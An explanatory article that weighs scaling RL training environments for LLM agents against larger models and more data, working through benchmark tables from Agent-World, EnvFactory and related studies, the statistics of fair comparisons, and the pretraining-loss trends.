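With 200 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. For the difference between two such results on separate sets of tasks, it is 5 points, so a change of less than about 10 points could easily be chance. Using the same tasks before and after training reduces the uncertainty, and so does averaging over several environments. Repeating each task eight times helps less than adding new tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

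Which score matters most depends on where the agent will work. If an agent gains 30 points on new requests, 28 on the same calendar with renamed tools and 2 on calendars from other companies, it is ready for a company that uses only the original calendar, but not for a firm that sells the agent to customers with different calendars. If the firm can let the agent practise in each customer's system first, it should also give the trained agent and the original model the same short period of practice in a new calendar and compare their scores afterwards.

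## Comparing more environments with larger models and more data

A developer who wants a better agent can spend money on more environments, a larger model, or more tasks and recordings for existing environments. Fang, Cai and colleagues argue in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* that the breadth of an agent's skill with tools depends closely on how diverse its training environments are. Many papers show that agents improve after training in many environments, but a larger model or a bigger dataset might have produced the same improvement for less money.

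### What a fair comparison requires

To measure the effect of the number of environments, an experiment has to vary that number while keeping the starting model, tasks and compute the same. In RL, compute depends mainly on the number of attempts, their length and the size of the model.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 services with ten tasks each. Training an agent on only 100 of the services also cuts the number of tasks from 20,000 to 1,000. If this agent does worse than one trained on all 2,000 services, having fewer tasks could be the cause. The developer can avoid this problem by generating 200 tasks for each of the 100 services, so that both agents train on 20,000 tasks.

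| Question | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Do more sets of rules help? | Number of environments | Starting model, total tasks, number of attempts |
| Do more tasks help? | Tasks per environment | Starting model, environments, number of attempts |
| Does a larger model help? | Size of the model | Environments, tasks, and either attempts or compute |
| Does practice beat recordings? | RL or SFT | Starting model, environments, compute |

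A larger model uses more compute per attempt, so a comparison of model sizes can give both models the same number of training attempts or the same compute, but not both. The cost of pretraining matters to a company that builds its own models but not to a developer who downloads an open one, though a larger model still costs that developer more each time the agent runs.

Two earlier experiments come close to this standard. Cutting the number of tools in RandomWorld but not the number of tasks made almost no difference, while training on more RLVE generators for the same number of steps improved every model. The results may differ because RandomWorld's tools mostly behaved alike, so they added less variety than the RLVE generators did.

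### *Agent-World*'s curve

*Agent-World* trained models with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested them in four areas. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. It rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then more slowly. The table shows the results for its 8-billion-parameter model with 0 and 1,978 environments.

| Test (% correct) | No environments | 1,978 environments |
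|---|---|---|
| MCP-Mark, Postgres | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| BFCL, web search | 7.0 | 47.0 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 35.4 | 44.5 |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 26.5 | 40.0 |

The final scores for multi-turn requests and airline tasks come from the paper's main results, so the last column averages slightly less than 38.5.

Half of the average improvement comes from web search, where the score rose by 40 points. The Postgres scores suggest a test of only 21 tasks, so the agent went from solving about one to about four. With different test areas, the curve could have been much flatter.

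The paper doesn't report how many tasks or how much compute each model on the curve received. If every environment came with its own tasks, the model trained on 10 environments also had far fewer tasks than the model trained on 1,978. The curve would then show the combined effect of more environments and more tasks.

The curve starts at an average of 18.4%, exactly what the untrained Qwen3 model scores in the main results. But the standard training procedure begins with SFT on 40,000 trajectories from a stronger ByteDance model, before any RL. If the other models on the curve had this SFT, some of their improvement comes from imitating the stronger model. Testing a model with the SFT but no RL would show how much.

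The shape of the curve is weak evidence that the SFT did little on its own. If every trained model had the full SFT, its benefit should already appear at 10 environments, but the paper describes the large jumps as coming later. However, the SFT trajectories came from the same kind of generated environments as the RL tasks. If the researchers also limited the SFT data to the chosen environments, the amount of SFT data grew along the curve too.

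The slower improvement after 500 environments is also hard to interpret. The later environments may repeat rules from the earlier ones, or the model may be too small to benefit from more variety. Running the same experiment with a larger model would help tell these explanations apart.

### An 8-billion-parameter model against larger ones

*Agent-World* also compares its trained models with much larger ones, including Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. The last column of the table gives the unweighted average of the τ²-Bench scores for retail, telecom and airline services.

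| Model | MCP-Mark | BFCL V4 | τ²-Bench, printed average | τ²-Bench, average of three services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 2.4 | 40.4 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 3.4 | 41.0 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 7.5 | 46.7 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 235B | 5.8 | 47.9 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| *Agent-World*, 8B | 8.9 | 51.4 | 61.8 | 54.6 |
| *Agent-World*, 14B | 13.3 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 High | 53.1 | 62.9 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
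| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3 | 73.2 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter *Agent-World* model has a higher printed average than Qwen3-235B on all three benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, however, the averages for the two *Agent-World* models appear to leave out the airline score, while the average for Qwen3-235B includes it.

Averaging the same services for both models reverses the result. Qwen3-235B leads the 8-billion-parameter model by 58.5 to 54.6 across all three services, and by about 65 to 62 across retail and telecom only. The *Agent-World* website repeats the higher averages.

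The small model's lead over Qwen3-235B on BFCL should also be interpreted carefully. Qwen3-235B did better on web search, memory and multi-turn requests. It fell behind mainly on one set of single-turn requests, where it scored 37.4% and the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.2%. Given its size, Qwen3-235B probably failed there because of how it formatted its calls. This set makes up a tenth of the BFCL total, so a score of 90.2% on it would have raised Qwen3-235B's total to about 53, ahead of the small model's 51.4.

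On MCP-Mark, the small model's lead comes entirely from the Postgres tasks. Qwen3-235B did better on the tasks that use Notion, a note-taking service, and the two models tied or nearly tied on files, GitHub and web browsing. Each model solved fewer than one task in ten.

Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model came close to one with almost 30 times as many parameters, and it costs much less to run. *Agent-World*'s training raised the smaller model's scores by 6.5 points on MCP-Mark, 11 on BFCL and 28 on τ²-Bench. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 235-billion-parameter one, with no extra training, raised scores by 3.4, 7.5 and 32 points. On these tests, the training raised scores roughly as much as moving to the larger model did. That training includes the 40,000 trajectories from a stronger model, so not all of the gains can be attributed to RL in the environments.

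*Agent-World*'s two small models, trained with 1,978 environments, scored far below the leading models of the time. *Agent-World* states in its abstract that its models consistently outperform strong proprietary ones, but in its main results both score below GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on all three benchmarks. The developers of those three models don't publish the models' sizes or how many environments they used, so it is unclear whether the gap comes from model size, the number of environments or something else.

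### EnvFactory and the value of a few good environments

In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 85 environments with 842 tools and used them to train Qwen3 models of three sizes, first with SFT and then with RL. They repeated the training with random sets of 50 and 75 environments. All three models did better on BFCL's multi-turn tasks with each increase in the number of environments.

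Going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues interpret as diminishing returns. The first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so even if every environment helped equally, the second step would bring only 40% of the gain of the first. Xu and colleagues also don't report whether the three sets had the same number of tasks.

Xu and colleagues then compared their agents with agents trained in EnvScaler and Agent World Model. The scores are averages over four tool-use benchmarks.

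| Training suite | Environments | Tasks | Score, 4B model | Score, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The suite with the fewest environments did best and the one with the most did worst, but the suites differ in too many other ways to conclude that extra environments do harm. EnvFactory and EnvScaler include an SFT stage, while Agent World Model uses only RL. The tasks also differ. EnvFactory's requests leave out details that a person would expect the agent to work out, such as the identifier of a booking mentioned earlier. The comparison does show that having many environments doesn't guarantee a good agent. Xu and colleagues ran the tests themselves, and EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter agent still beat theirs on BFCL's multi-turn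 tasks, 51.9% to 49.0%.

The same results allow a rough comparison between environments and model size, because one team tested every model in the same way.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | After EnvFactory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 19.7 | +3.5 |
| 4B | 24.1 | 30.8 | +6.7 |
| 8B | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.2 |

The trained 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the untrained model of twice its size, but the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed well below the untrained 4-billion-parameter one. Training the 4-billion-parameter model took about 30 GPU-hours, not counting the work of generating environments and tasks. Pretraining a new model takes far more compute, so a developer who already has a model can easily justify this training. A developer who can choose between released models should also consider the larger one, since it needs no training.

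EnvFactory also compares RL with SFT on recorded trajectories. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model started at 33.5%. RL alone raised its score to 41.4%, SFT alone to 44.3%, and SFT followed by RL to 48.5%. RL alone was also less reliable, as it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-Bench score from 32.3% to 29.1%. The two stages used different numbers of examples, so these results aren't a fair comparison of the methods. They do suggest that RL helps even after a model has been trained to imitate good trajectories.

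### The same number of problems in more environments

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the number of environments while keeping the number of problems fixed. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 synthetic problems from a single environment, and another on 5,000 problems from each of four. In the single environment, the model writes a function that matches a description and some examples. In the other three, it predicts a function's output, finds an input that gives a certain output, or finds an input that makes a test fail.

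The model trained on four environments did significantly better on two mathematics benchmarks, which neither model had trained for. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, it solved slightly fewer problems than the other model when given one try, but more when given ten. The other model also improved on easy questions while getting worse on medium ones, a pattern the model trained on four environments did not show.

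This is better evidence for variety than *Agent-World*'s curve, because the total number of problems stayed the same. But the single-environment comparison used only one of the four environments. Predicting what a function returns resembles working through a calculation, so the environment that trains this skill might alone account for much of the gain in mathematics. Training a separate model in each of the four would test this.

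Sancaktar and colleagues also tested whether more real data would do as well. Increasing the number of real programming-contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 improved performance little, since it levelled off early with both sets. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones, without extra training steps, gave better programming results on most measures than using the 81,000 real problems.

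They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 synthetic problems across the four environments. It did better in mathematics than a copy trained on 25,000 real problems, and solved more LiveCodeBench problems within ten tries. A smaller set of varied problems can therefore be more useful than a larger set of similar ones. The number of environments may not be the only reason, because the two sets also differ in difficulty and in how people or models wrote the problems.

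None of these problems requires an agent, because the model replies only once, as in RLVE. The four environments are therefore closer to four families of tasks. The experiment supports mixing different kinds of problems, but it doesn't show how much an agent would gain from training on a calendar with different permission rules.

### What developers do

Large developers rarely have to choose between more environments, larger models and more data. DeepSeek-V3.2 combined a very large pretrained model with RL in 1,827 generated environments, along with many coding and search tasks. DeepSeek reports that later training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, which is a lot for a stage that many developers once treated as minor.

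DeepSeek also ran one of the few relevant comparisons on a model of that size. RL on the generated agent tasks alone clearly improved results on τ²-Bench and two MCP tool-use benchmarks, while an earlier version whose RL covered only code and search showed no such improvement. The kind of environment therefore mattered, but the comparison didn't vary the number of environments.

Reports from 2026 describe similar mixtures. Rufus-Air and IQuest-Q1, for example, both had extensive SFT before RL in environments. Developers have also started to share environments in common formats such as OpenEnv, which the Calendar Gym uses. A common format lets a team add someone else's environment without rewriting its training program, which makes this approach easier for small teams.

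These choices show what developers think is worth paying for. But each new model usually changes the pretraining, the recordings and the environments at once, so it is hard to tell which change helps most.

### How little a long attempt can teach

A common objection to RL is that the agent may work for a long time and then learn only whether it passed or failed. Information theory puts a limit on how much such a result can tell it. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

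H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit of information per attempt when the probability of success, p, is 0.5, about 0.29 bits when p is 0.05, and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. This limit is the same for attempts of any length, so the information per token falls as tasks get longer. An attempt of 20,000 tokens gives at most 1 bit, while imitating a recording of the same length gives the model a target for every token the teacher wrote.

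*Agent-World* used eight attempts at each of its 5,000 RL tasks. The results of these 40,000 attempts contain at most 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. Its SFT stage used the same number of trajectories, but each one contained thousands of tokens to imitate. RL attempts can be up to 80,000 tokens long, so the developer may have to generate a lot of text for each bit.

The objection is a good reason not to use RL to teach facts, since a model can learn the names of a calendar's tools far more efficiently by reading their descriptions. It is also a good reason to start with pretraining and SFT, which make the agent succeed often enough for each result to provide some information.

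But the number of bits doesn't measure their usefulness. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to calendars, whereas the result of an attempt shows whether the model's own way of sharing a calendar works. A few such results can change a habit that affects thousands of later tasks. In EnvFactory, RL after SFT raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 27.3 to 30.8 with only 953 generated conversations.

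The limit also applies only to a single pass-or-fail reward. Rewards for partial progress carry more information if the checks behind them are sound, and tool replies carry even more. GRPO uses these replies only as context for the agent's next action, but methods such as early experience train the model to predict them, so it can learn from them directly. Developers can therefore get more information from each attempt without building another environment.

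### The case for better pretraining

The case for larger models rests on a record of steady improvement. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen:

L = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁ … x_{N−1})]

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and N is the number of tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers also call L the log-perplexity.

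In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods other than pretraining make use of intelligence that pretraining produces. He published OpenAI's own figures, in which log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and to below 0.8 for recent models. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

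*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to 13 of these models for the evaluator METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving. Anyone who favours scaling environments because they think pretraining has stopped improving therefore has to explain these figures.

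They don't show that size alone is responsible. A model's loss can also fall because it trained on more or better text, or because its developer found a more efficient training method. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and newer models may have trained on more code. This last concern is less serious because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that the choice of test text made little difference to a similar analysis of open models.

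In reply, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the loss record of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has reservations about using it to set limits on AI development, because it leaves out everything a model gains from RL and because developers can shift it by changing the training mix or the test format. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more RL, which may be riskier.

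The first reservation matters most for comparing the routes. Kaplan sets the losses of several OpenAI models beside an index of their overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, while o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to RL. The effect was smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

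Later training can therefore add as much as a large improvement in pretraining. But o3 also reasons at length before it answers, which takes extra compute with every use. And RL can include practice on mathematics problems with a single answer as well as in environments with tools. The index doesn't separate these, so the table is better evidence for RL in general than for environment scaling.

Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from sources other than lower pretraining loss, using 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so changes in loss don't account for about half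 of that pace (52%, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%).

That half includes better SFT data, longer reasoning and imitation of stronger models as well as RL, so environments could have contributed at most that much. Ivanov is also unsure whether the figure holds for the leading closed models.

A finding from Epoch AI suggests that gains from RL depend on what the model practised. Several measures of AI capability began to rise faster at about the time when developers increased RL and let models reason for longer, but WeirdML V2 scores did not. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible explanation, according to Epoch AI, is that recent RL had not focused on this situation. That would be consistent with other experiments, which found weak transfer between unlike environments.

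### Can the routes help each other?

Adding environments may help a larger model more than a smaller one. With GRPO, an agent learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves. Suppose a small model solves each of a set of hard tasks 1% of the time and a larger one 10% of the time. With groups of eight attempts, about 8% of the small model's groups contain both successes and failures, compared with 57% of the larger model's. The larger model can therefore learn from environments that would teach the small model little.

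A large model can learn things from environments that text rarely records, such as what to do after its own mistakes. Better pretraining also makes familiar environments too easy, so stronger models need harder or more varied ones to keep getting a training signal. AdA's results are consistent with this, since larger game-playing agents gained more from a larger pool of tasks.

For LLM agents, a developer can test the idea by comparing how much two models gain from the same environments:

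interaction = (gain of the larger model) − (gain of the smaller model)

A positive result means the routes reinforce each other. Zero means their benefits add up, and a negative result means one partly replaces the other.

| Training and test | Smaller model's gain | Larger model's gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-World*, MCP-Mark, 8B and 14B | 6.5 | 9.9 | +3.4 |
| *Agent-World*, BFCL, 8B and 14B | 11.0 | 14.8 | +3.8 |
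| *Agent-World*, τ²-Bench (three services), 8B and 14B | 28.4 | 28.5 | +0.1 |
| EnvFactory, four benchmarks, 1.7B and 4B | 3.5 | 6.7 | +3.2 |
| EnvFactory, four benchmarks, 4B and 8B | 6.7 | 4.2 | −2.5 |

Most of the interactions are small and positive, but one is clearly negative. The *Agent-World* figures may also favour the larger model, because they include its two extra rounds of targeted practice. Before those rounds, the larger model had gained 11.4 points on BFCL, hardly more than the smaller model. *Agent-World* doesn't specify whether the smaller model also had them.

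A stronger test would train a small and a large model in both 100 and 2,000 environments, with the same total number of tasks and attempts in all four cases. It would also include a version of each model trained with SFT but not RL. If the large model kept improving beyond the point where the small one levelled off, the flattening of *Agent-World*'s curve would look like a limit of small models. If both levelled off at the same point, the generator would be the more likely cause, and a developer would do better to make its environments more varied than to use a larger model or add another thousand similar environments.
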